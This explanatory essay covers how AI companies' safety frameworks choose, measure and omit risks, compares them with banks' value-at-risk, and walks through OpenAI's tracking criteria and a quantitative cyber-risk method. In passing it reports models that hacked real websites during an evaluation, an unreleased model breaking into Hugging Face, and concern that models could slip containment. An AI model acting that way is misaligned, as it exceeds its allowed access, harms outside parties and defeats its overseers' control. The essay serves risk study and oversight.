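# How AI safety frameworks choose which risks to quantify, and how to handle the risks they omit

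## What safety frameworks are and what it means to quantify a risk

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The frameworks concentrate on a few dangers and give other harms less attention or none. Nearly all cover the risk that a model helps someone make biological or chemical weapons, and most also cover cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own in harmful ways. Even for these dangers, companies usually measure what a model can do rather than how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be.

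The first frameworks appeared in late 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and METR, a research organization that tests AI models, wrote a primer on the idea. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 developers promised to publish frameworks, and by June 2025 more than a dozen firms had done so, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so its account is a better guide to what developers intend than to whether their frameworks work.

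Developers first published frameworks voluntarily, but in some places the law now requires it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the accompanying Code of Practice asks its signatories to draw up a framework, though not necessarily to publish all of it. Legislators have also defined for themselves which harms count, and their definitions do not always match the companies'. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how such laws will change practice.

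### How a framework works

A safety framework usually starts with a threat model, followed by a capability threshold, an evaluation, a set of safeguards and finally a decision. Biological weapons are the clearest example because developers have worked on that risk the longest.

A threat model describes how a specific harm could come about, including who or what causes it, the steps involved, and the result. Analysts may start with a catastrophe, such as the release of a pathogen, and ask where an AI model would help the attacker, or they may start with what the model can do and ask who might misuse it. One threat model in the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who use an AI system to obtain and deploy a known type of chemical or biological weapon.

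The company then sets a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For the threat just described, Anthropic sets this threshold at the point where a model could "significantly help" such people. A model reaches a higher threshold, for new kinds of weapon, if a well-funded team could use it in place of the world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to making them.

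The company then evaluates the model. Staff and outside experts ask it exam-style questions, give it practical tasks, and try to talk it into giving dangerous help (red-teaming). Some companies start with quick tests and run in-depth ones only if the results are worrying. If the model reaches the threshold or comes too close to it, the company applies safeguards. Anthropic's include classifiers (separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones), restricted access for vetted users, and protection against theft of the model.

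Last, somebody has to decide whether the residual risk, which remains after safeguards, is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. Companies differ on what they compare the risk with. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon ask how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The Forum warns that this invites "risk creep", in which a series of models may each add too little risk to matter while the total keeps growing.

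People in the field call this arrangement an "if-then" commitment: if a model can do X, the company will do Y. Its appeal is that a company can put off paying for heavy safeguards until they are necessary, while committing to them in advance. But companies can revise these commitments or apply them flexibly. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to relax a threshold when a model crosses it harmlessly, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even when it technically has not. If so, companies will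 use thresholds more to guide their judgment than to replace it.

### Three things people call quantifying

Anthropic (2026) says the Risk Reports it now publishes every few months "quantify risk" across its deployed models, but their headline results are given in words. In August 2026, for example, the company raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings (roughly, AI systems with wide access working against the people who rely on them) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). People use "quantify" for at least three activities.

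One way to quantify a risk is to score the model, for example by finding that it answers 70% of a set of virology questions correctly. Another is to place the model in a tier. Anthropic treats its Mythos 5 model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. A few developers tie tiers directly to scores. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks, while most companies rely more on judgment.

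The remaining activity is estimating how likely a harm is and how large it would be. This is what safety engineers ordinarily mean by risk. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, quote the international standard for medical devices, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the estimate into parts that one can study separately. For deliberate attacks the parts are:

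expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An AI model's contribution to a risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk without it. Only an estimate of this difference quantifies the risk. A score or tier measures the model's ability, so it does not quantify the risk.

The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows the limits of the first two activities. The model did better on Anthropic's biological tests than earlier models had, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer confidently rule out the model helping people with a basic science background build a weapon. As a precaution, it applied the safeguards of a higher tier, AI Safety Level 3. Neither the test score, the tier, nor the conclusion that Anthropic couldn't rule out the risk gives a probability that the model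 would help someone build a weapon.

The same test score and tier can correspond to very different levels of risk. Suppose a model raises the chance that an amateur group's attempted biological attack succeeds from 1% to 2%. If one group in the world tries each year, the model adds one expected attack per century. If twenty groups try, it adds one every five years. If each successful attack kills 1,000 people, the model adds 10 expected deaths a year with one group and 200 with twenty. If each kills a million, the figures are 10,000 and 200,000. These four cases differ in how many people want to attempt an attack and how far the pathogen would spread, and testing the model can't determine either.

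Safeguards can also fail without changing the score or the tier. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The models' abilities did not change when the gap came to light, but Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The danger was presumably limited because the users were contractors and not the general public. Still, whether the filters were on was a risk factor, meaning a condition whose change alters the likelihood or size of a harm, and a test score would not have shown that they were off.

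Other industries quantify risk more precisely. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI safety frameworks typically have no explicit threshold of this sort, as Bengio and colleagues observe. According to the Forum, this is because nuclear engineers can draw on long records of component failure, whereas AI developers depend on expert opinion. Murray and colleagues, who are promoting their own method, argue that even rough numbers are more useful than adjectives because they can be proven wrong. If a forecaster predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays flat, the model clearly needs work, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise is hard to disprove.

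Scores and tiers can still be useful, since a company can sensibly install filters without knowing how many terrorists there are. But it cannot use tiers to compare dangers. Ziosi and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies can tell whether the same level in biology and in automated AI research represents the same amount of risk, and nobody inside may be able to either.

### Omitted risks

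An omitted risk is one that a framework or risk estimate does not measure. The company may have left it out on purpose, nobody may have thought of it, or there may be no method for measuring it.

Companies often leave risks out of their frameworks deliberately, and the choice is often defensible. Anthropic writes that its policy is not meant to be comprehensive and that its usage rules and its research on societal impacts deal with other harms. OpenAI's framework covers only risks that pass five tests. When companies state these choices openly, outsiders can dispute them. For instance, thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, but acknowledges the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

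Risks that nobody thought of are harder to illustrate, because anyone who names one has already thought of it. The best candidates come to light after something has gone wrong. thezvi recounts that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. Frameworks use evaluations to measure risk, but evaluations can also cause harm. Someone at Anthropic may have worried about leaky test environments in general, but evidently nobody was checking this one. The contractors' missing filters are another example, and they show that a company can overlook part of a risk it tracks closely.

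Some harms are hard to quantify because no established method suits them. Murray and colleagues designed their approach for attacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, and they do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labor market. These harms have no single chain of events to assign probabilities to. Frameworks sometimes include a risk even when there is no established way to assess it. Most include harmful autonomous behavior, for example, although the Forum concedes that it lacks established means of assessment.

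A framework can also omit a risk for more than one reason. One of OpenAI's criteria for including a risk is that it be measurable, so the company has chosen to leave out harms that no one can yet measure. Outsiders often can't tell why a risk is missing. Bengio and colleagues note that existing frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. A reader of most of those frameworks could not tell why. The reason matters because it affects how to fix the gap. People can ask a company to defend a choice, but they have to find an oversight first, and a missing method calls for research or, in the meantime, an honest guess.

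### Value at risk and the comparison with banks

Banks have had a version of this problem for decades. Their best-known risk measure is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank expects a portfolio to exceed on only a stated small share of days. If a trading desk has a one-day 99% VaR of $20 million, the bank expects to lose more than $20 million on 1% of trading days, or two or three of the about 250 trading days in a year. VaR does not measure how large the losses on those days could be. A desk that would lose $21 million on such a day and a desk that would lose $2 billion can have the same VaR. VaR also leaves out any risk that the bank did not include in the calculation. A bank computes VaR by working out how the portfolio's value changes with a list of risk factors, such as interest rates, share prices and exchange rates. Suppose that a desk holds corporate bonds, and that the list includes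 the yields on government bonds but not the extra yield that companies have to pay. The calculation then treats that extra yield as constant, so the VaR will probably be too low, and nobody can tell by how much from the figure alone.

Banking is a useful comparison because a VaR figure covers only the risks someone has listed, though it sounds like a statement about the whole portfolio. The same is true of the statement that an AI model's "risk is low". Banks have lost money on unlisted risks. Supervisors have studied those losses, whereas AI developers have no comparable history to learn from. Some supervisors now require banks to keep a separate account of "risks not in VaR".

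The main limit of the comparison is that banks can check their forecasts against daily results, about 250 a year, while AI developers have few catastrophes to check against. If a bank's losses exceeded the 99% VaR on ten days in a year instead of two or three, its model is almost certainly wrong. If bad days were independent, a correct model would produce such a year less than once in a thousand years. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm to validate their estimates against. They make a partial exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on the risk. By a standard rule of thumb, *n* years without an event are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 3/*n* a year. Even after twenty years without an attack, then, the true rate could be as high as one every seven years or so. Most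 of those years also came before AI models could help with an attack.

But the banks' advantage is smaller for risks their models omit. If the extra yield on corporate bonds hardly moves all year, a VaR model that leaves it out will keep passing its daily checks until the yield jumps.

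## Choosing which risks to track

A bank can start its list of risk factors from what it owns, because its trading positions show which prices and interest rates would hurt it. An AI company has no such inventory. People could use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so the company has to choose among harms that mostly haven't happened yet. A risk is tracked if the framework sets thresholds for it and requires regular measurement. The choice matters because tracked risks come with evaluations, safeguards and sometimes a commitment to stop development, while other risks get whatever the company's other policies provide.

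Developers vary widely in how much they explain their choices. Google DeepMind has cited "early research" to support its list, which gives outsiders little to examine. Anthropic has said that it evaluates models' ability to do AI research first because that is "more tractable to assess". Ease of measurement is a good reason to start there, but it doesn't show how bad the harm would be. OpenAI has gone further and published a set of tests for deciding which risks to track, and anyone can apply them to any risk.

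### OpenAI's five tests

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an area of AI capability if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of model ability that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model in the area would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
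4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to head it off.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for these criteria, though it doesn't specify which ones it borrowed.

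OpenAI's second criterion, that a risk be measurable, requires an evaluation of what a model can do, with a score that changes with the danger. It doesn't require an estimate of how likely the harm is, so a risk can count as measurable without being quantified. A harm that depends mainly on who uses a model, or on how many people do, will tend to fail the criterion, even if a statistician could estimate it quite well from other evidence. The criterion also favors risks that people have already studied. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, describes the tracked categories as established areas in which the company has mature evaluations.

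Under the fourth criterion, OpenAI compares every model with the tools of 2021, not with the previous model. This fixed baseline avoids the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. But an assessor can often get an old harm through the test, or keep it out, by describing it more or less specifically. Fraud in general isn't net new because it existed in 2021, but fraud in which one person holds a million tailored conversations with victims at the same time is net new because that wasn't possible then.

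The criteria leave a lot of room for judgment, as OpenAI's own list shows. One of its three tracked categories is AI self-improvement, the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research. OpenAI calls the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and describes its consequences as hard to predict. The company worries that new dangers could appear faster than its staff can find and control them. The severe harm would therefore come from a danger nobody has yet specified, rather than directly from faster research. The worry is reasonable, but it relies on a generous reading of "severe". OpenAI was stricter about models that copy themselves and acquire resources on their own, and left that risk off the tracked list because the threat model needed more work.

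The 2025 criteria were still in use in November 2026, although OpenAI had begun to replace the framework that contains them. By mid-August, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model had shown signs of reaching the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that would build on the current one. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the testing of two new models, still had the same three tracked categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*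 (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

### Four risks put through the tests

OpenAI has published decisions on biological weapons, nuclear weapons and persuasion, but it doesn't go through the criteria one by one for the last two. Mass surveillance is neither a tracked category nor one of the "Research Categories" that serve as the company's watch list. In the table below, "OpenAI" marks verdicts that the company has stated or that follow from its decision to track the risk, and "Inferred" marks verdicts reached by applying its definitions.

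| Test | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Persuasion | Mass surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass (OpenAI) | Unclear (inferred) | Pass (inferred) | Pass (inferred) |
| Measurable | Pass (OpenAI) | Fail (inferred) | Pass (inferred) | Fail (inferred) |
| Severe | Pass (OpenAI) | Pass (OpenAI) | Fail (OpenAI) | Fail (inferred) |
| Net new | Pass (OpenAI) | Unclear (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) | Pass (inferred) |
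| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass (OpenAI) | Pass (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |
| Treatment in the 2025 framework | Tracked | Watch list | Left to other policies | On neither list |

Biological weapons fit the criteria very closely. OpenAI can trace the path from a model's advice to an attack, and it tests models on five stages of that path, from the first idea to the release of the agent. A novel pathogen could kill millions. The company compares the help a model gives a novice with what the same novice could have done using the tools of 2021. Nobody can call back a pathogen once it has begun to spread. Whoever chose the criteria may well have had this risk in mind.

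Nuclear weapons are clearly severe enough to track, but OpenAI gives two reasons for keeping them on the watch list. One is that the expertise needed for a working weapon is classified, so the company can't fully study or measure the danger outside a classified setting. The other is that an attacker would still need fissile material and specialized equipment, which a model can't supply. This bears on whether the threat is plausible and whether AI adds much to it. If the physical barriers are as high as OpenAI believes, the risk from its models may be small, but if the problem is secrecy, the company doesn't know how large the risk is. OpenAI trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and plans to consult US national security officials about how to assess the rest, which seems sensible in either case.

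Suppose a government wants to carry out mass surveillance by reading all its citizens' private messages. If 50 million people each send 40 messages a day, it has two billion messages to read daily. At 5,000 messages per reader, that would take 400,000 people, but a language model removes the need for them. So the harm is plausible and, at that scale and cost, net new. It is hard to measure, though, because a test of the model would show only that it summarizes messages accurately, as any good model does, while the danger depends on which government has the messages and what restrains it. The harm also fits poorly with OpenAI's definition of severity, which is based on deaths, grave injuries and dollars, because surveillance mainly harms people by taking away their privacy and making them afraid to speak. A later government could remedy the harm by dismantling the system, unless the system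 helps the present government stay in power indefinitely.

### Why five tests leave out so much

Even if each of the five criteria excludes few risks, together they can exclude many. Suppose a company starts with 100 candidate risks and 20 of them fail each criterion. If the same 20 fail every time, 80 risks remain. If no risk fails more than one criterion, none remain. If the criteria are statistically independent, about 33 remain, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

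The same arithmetic applies to doubts about a single risk. An assessor who is 80% sure that a risk meets each criterion should be only about 33% sure that it meets all five, if the doubts are independent. In practice the doubts overlap, because someone who understands a threat poorly will be unsure whether it is plausible, how to measure it and how bad it would be. This overlap raises the combined probability above 33%, but never above the probability for the most doubtful criterion.

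A rule of this kind also doesn't let strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. When safety engineers multiply the probability of a harm by its severity, a large enough harm can matter even if it is unlikely. But under OpenAI's criteria, a danger that could kill a million people stays off the tracked list if nobody can test for it, just as a minor harm would. OpenAI reduces this problem by committing to further research on the risks it puts on its watch list, but it doesn't promise to measure them at each release.

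Because failing one criterion is enough to exclude a risk, OpenAI needs to give only one reason for leaving it out. Someone who designed an excellent test for surveillance would have answered one objection without knowing how many others remained. Publishing a company's verdict on all five criteria for each rejected risk would add a few pages, but it would make the list much easier to challenge.

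### How severe is severe?

OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm. Its own is in the Preparedness Framework. The other is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. That second definition includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. If the "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars in the Preparedness Framework mean at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, its thresholds are about 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money. When OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

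Suppose an attacker uses a model's help to make a chemical agent and releases it in a railway station, killing 200 people, gravely injuring another 600 and causing $3 billion in losses. Under the Preparedness Framework, 800 casualties and $3 billion both fall short of severe harm. The attack exceeds both thresholds in the compliance document, the first by a factor of four and the second by a factor of three.

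The difference might not matter much in this example. OpenAI applies the severity test to a whole area of capability, and it already tracks biological and chemical weapons because worse attacks are possible. The safeguards it builds against an attack that would kill 5,000 people should also hinder one that would kill 200. People are therefore better protected from a moderately severe harm if it shares a category with a catastrophic one.

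Now suppose that a model directing rail traffic sends two trains onto the same track, and that 200 people die. This accident has no worse relative on the tracked list. The compliance document has a low enough floor, but OpenAI currently applies it to four categories of risk, and the accident doesn't obviously belong to any of them. They are the four that the EU's Code of Practice names:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
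- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, such as election interference
- loss of control, meaning that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

A signaling error by a model that its operators can still switch off is probably none of these. Lowering the minimum death toll from thousands to 50 would not by itself bring the accident into scope.

The definitions differ in what they count as well as in their thresholds. OpenAI's own floor includes grave injuries, while the 50-death figure counts only deaths and requires them to occur in a single incident. If a model helped 500 poisoners kill ten people each, the 5,000 deaths would be severe under the Preparedness Framework, provided OpenAI adds the cases together. No single poisoning would come near 50 deaths. OpenAI presents the 50-death figure as an example of a severe harm, so it could still treat the poisonings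 as a systemic risk, but neither threshold requires it to.

OpenAI says it sets a high floor so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. This is a fair defense of the floor's height, but a less convincing defense of measuring harm in deaths and economic damage. Using AI to steal an election without violence might cause no deaths and no calculable economic damage, in which case changing the number of deaths required would make no difference.

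### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and brought it back

Persuasion was one of the risks OpenAI tracked in the first version of its framework in 2023. OpenAI rated models on a scale from low to critical, and models of the period reached medium. A model at the high level would be roughly as persuasive as a person able to bring about change across a whole country. The definition of the critical level, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, required content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

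In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and did not put it on the watch list. Its main arguments were that persuasion risks do not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions from society at large. OpenAI pointed to its work on a technical standard for labeling where digital content comes from, and to its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California. It said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are, forbid customers to use them for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigate influence operations.

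OpenAI brought persuasion back in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", because its compliance document has to cover the risks that the EU Code names. The new definition covers the strategic distortion of human behavior, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI treats this risk in less detail than the others. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, it describes three tiers of increasing danger and reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm. The manipulation section has a risk tier heading but no levels under it. The company calls its approach "exploratory" because the area is new, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

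OpenAI's claim that the area is new is hard to accept, because the company had four levels for persuasion in 2023. OpenAI might reasonably answer that persuasion and manipulation are different. A model that gives voters good arguments is persuasive without being manipulative, and a test that counts how many people change their minds doesn't distinguish good arguments from tricks. That would be a reason to replace the old scale, but it doesn't explain why the new scale is empty more than two years later.

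Nuclear risk returned in much the same way, which shows that a regulator can put a risk on a company's list without causing anyone to measure it. The EU category explicitly includes nuclear weapons, but OpenAI repeats its earlier reasons for not being able to study them fully, and none of its three tiers for weapons mentions them.

OpenAI used to rate its models on persuasion, so difficulty measuring it is probably not why it is missing from the tracked list. Interpreting a high rating is harder, because a model could be good at arguing openly with someone who wants to discuss a question but poor at covertly influencing people by slipping remarks into conversations about other things.

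Suppose that one open conversation with a model moves people's opinion of a policy by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that months of covert remarks move it by half a point. The company could then learn little about how well a covert campaign would work from a high score on a test of open persuasion. But open persuasion could still matter a great deal. If one citizen in twenty had such a conversation and the change lasted, average opinion would move by half a point, as much as if a covert campaign had reached everybody.

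OpenAI had a defensible reason to remove persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025. Even a large shift in opinion would not by itself kill thousands of people, so it would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition does not include damage to an election, and most of the argument is about whether it should.

### The argument over short lists

Tracking a risk properly takes a lot of computing power and can delay training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI extended the monitoring of its models during training and testing, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. No company will accept this much computing and delay for dozens of harms. A framework that credibly promises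 to stop development probably has to reserve that promise for a few dangers that would justify it.

Long lists also produce more false alarms. Suppose each evaluation has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting that a model has crossed a threshold. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per model is about 14% with three tracked risks and about 64% with twenty. Staff who see a false alarm with most new models will learn to explain alarms away, and they may do the same with a real one. This is a good reason to insist on measurable risks, since a vague threshold will produce more errors and leave more room to argue about them.

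Defenders of a short list can add that leaving a risk out of the framework doesn't mean ignoring it. OpenAI bans political campaigning with its products and trains its models to refuse dangerous nuclear questions. Anthropic also has usage rules for harms outside its framework. A company might well catch more influence operations by watching for networks of suspicious accounts than by testing a model's persuasiveness before release. The same model can write a speech for a legitimate candidate or a thousand messages for a fake one, and a company can only tell which by monitoring how the model is used.

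Mowshowitz rejects this defense in the case of persuasion. He accepts that society has to respond to many of the milder problems, and that other teams at OpenAI can handle them. But he argues that no social response could cope with a model that can convince almost anyone of almost anything, and he doubts that one could cope even with the level below. In his view, a preparedness framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems. If OpenAI waits until a model is dangerously persuasive to decide how to measure persuasion, it will have no earlier results for comparison and little time to build safeguards.

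He identifies a real difference between a framework and the policies that are supposed to fill its gaps. A usage ban restricts customers once a model is on sale, whereas a capability threshold applies to the company before then and defines what result should make it hesitate. OpenAI could enforce its ban on political campaigning perfectly and still have no agreed point at which a model is too persuasive to release. Outsiders would also find it hard to check how well the other policies work, because a company that isn't tracking a risk hasn't committed to reporting on it with each new model.

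The Hugging Face break-in gives the critics some further support. In 2025 OpenAI had put "long-range autonomy", which it defined as a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, on its watch list instead of tracking it. The break-in looks much like this. OpenAI had considered the possibility: it tracked cybersecurity and had warned that a model with both abilities might get around the barriers used to contain it. Still, it had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it judged most dangerous. Any short list depends on such judgments, and OpenAI revised this one only after the break-in, when it decided to monitor many more activities.

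The costs that justify a short list, however, come mostly from safeguards and pauses. Measuring an ability costs a company much less than halting work because of it. False alarms also matter less if the agreed response to a high score is to investigate and publish. Cost is therefore a much stronger reason to limit the risks that can stop a release than to limit the risks the company measures. In 2025, OpenAI could have ruled out ever halting development over persuasion and still committed to testing every new model for it.

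## Putting numbers on a tracked risk

Here is an invented example of an estimate for a tracked risk. Criminals attempt 100 attacks a year, 4% of the attacks succeed without AI, and each success costs the victims $50 million. The expected loss is 100 × 0.04 × $50 million, or $200 million a year. If help from an AI model raises the success rate to 6%, the expected loss rises to $300 million, so the model adds $100 million a year.

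The arithmetic is easy, but the 6% is hard to obtain because nobody can watch criminals carry out 100 attacks with an unreleased model. Murray and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI have published a six-step method for estimating such numbers.

### The six steps

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Lists of attackers, targets and types of attack | A few combinations worth modeling |
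| 2. Break each scenario down | Knowledge of how such attacks proceed | Number of attackers, attempts, steps to success, and damage |
| 3. Estimate the baseline | Past attack rates, case studies, expert review | A value for each part without AI |
| 4. Choose indicators | Existing tests of AI models | A test for each part, with its tasks ranked by difficulty |
| 5. Estimate AI's effect | Baselines, test tasks, experts' judgments | A value and a range for each part at several levels of AI ability |
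| 6. Combine the parts | All the values and ranges | A probability distribution for yearly harm |

In cybersecurity, the lists in the first step yield 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack. Murray and colleagues keep those that are realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to change with AI. They acknowledge that these criteria favor familiar attacks over new ones.

In the second step, the analyst has to compromise on how finely to break down an attack. Experts find a narrow question, such as whether an attacker would get past a particular defense, easier to answer than a broad one. But an analyst who splits an attack into narrow stages has to specify how it happens, and will miss some ways it could happen that an expert making a rough overall guess would have allowed for.

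For the third step, the team relies on historical records and on specialists who review the numbers. To test one reviewer, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities he was due to check, and he disputed all three. The test was small, but it suggests he was not simply approving what he saw.

In the fourth step, analysts need tests that the best models still partly fail, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. In August 2026, Anthropic kept its risk grade for automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests of that kind were no longer hard enough, according to the security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

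The fifth step ties test scores to probabilities. Murray and colleagues pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a test. For each task, they ask experts how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to succeed at a given step of the attack if that task is the hardest the model can solve. A model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. In the invented example, the experts might answer 4% for a model that solves none of the tasks, 5% if the hardest it solves is the second, 6% if it is the third and 9% if it is the fifth. When a new model comes out, the company tests it and looks up the matching probability. The experts can give their estimates in advance because they don't need to know anything about the new model.

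The experts follow a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone. They then meet to debate their answers, and experienced forecasters question their reasoning. Afterwards, each expert gives a final answer in private. For every number, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. Asking for more than a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence, but it slows the work. A scenario with ten parts and five levels of ability requires 50 of these four-part answers from each expert in each of two rounds.

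In the last step, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for each part from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible losses, from which an analyst can read off figures such as the chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. Each round uses only one expert's ranges because someone who is pessimistic about one part is often pessimistic about the others.

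### What the cyber demonstration found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part, so they could collect human estimates of AI's effect for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

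The demonstration used Cybench, a test with 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a test with 40 real software flaws. The best models of October 2025 solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The demonstration's "current" results describe those models, which are now more than a year old.

AI at that level raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected harm was even higher for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both tests. In some scenarios AI mostly drew in more attackers, and in others it mostly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

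Amateur phishing showed the largest relative increase for 2025 models, but it is also what the tests are least suited to measure. Phishing depends on deceiving people, which neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures. The simulated experts had to use a model's skill at hacking puzzles to guess how well it would write a fraudulent email.

Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, government espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One possible reason, given in the simulated experts' responses, is that clumsy AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. Some of the baseline ranges had a long upper tail, meaning a small chance of a very high value, while the simulated experts' ranges tended to be narrower and more symmetrical. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if AI changes nothing, so at least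 part of the apparent fall comes from the method.

The simulated experts also gave lower estimates than human experts in the one scenario where the team could compare them. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the computer combined all the estimates, the increase in risk could be more than ten times as high with the human experts' figures as with the simulated ones. If the other eight scenarios have the same bias, their estimates are too low. The human estimates had flaws too. One expert estimated a value with AI at a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task, however hard.

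Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the model's abilities, so their figures describe the risk before safeguards rather than the residual risk. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, which is sensible given the factor of ten.

### What rough numbers are good for

Murray and colleagues' main reason for producing numbers, even if nobody should act on the exact values, is that numbers can be proven wrong. This holds only if the estimates lead to predictions that somebody can check, and some of theirs do. In one ransomware scenario, for example, they predict that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks in which it both steals a victim's data and locks the victim out of it. They expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice, so if it doesn't come, something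 in the model is wrong.

Such checks are slow. In the invented example, AI raises the expected number of successful attacks from four a year to six. Even if 6% is exactly right, and the attacks are independent, about 28% of years will have four successes or fewer. One quiet year is therefore weak evidence. AI models, criminals and defenses would all change in the several years it would take to be sure. Murray and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest predicting the results of controlled experiments instead, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it.

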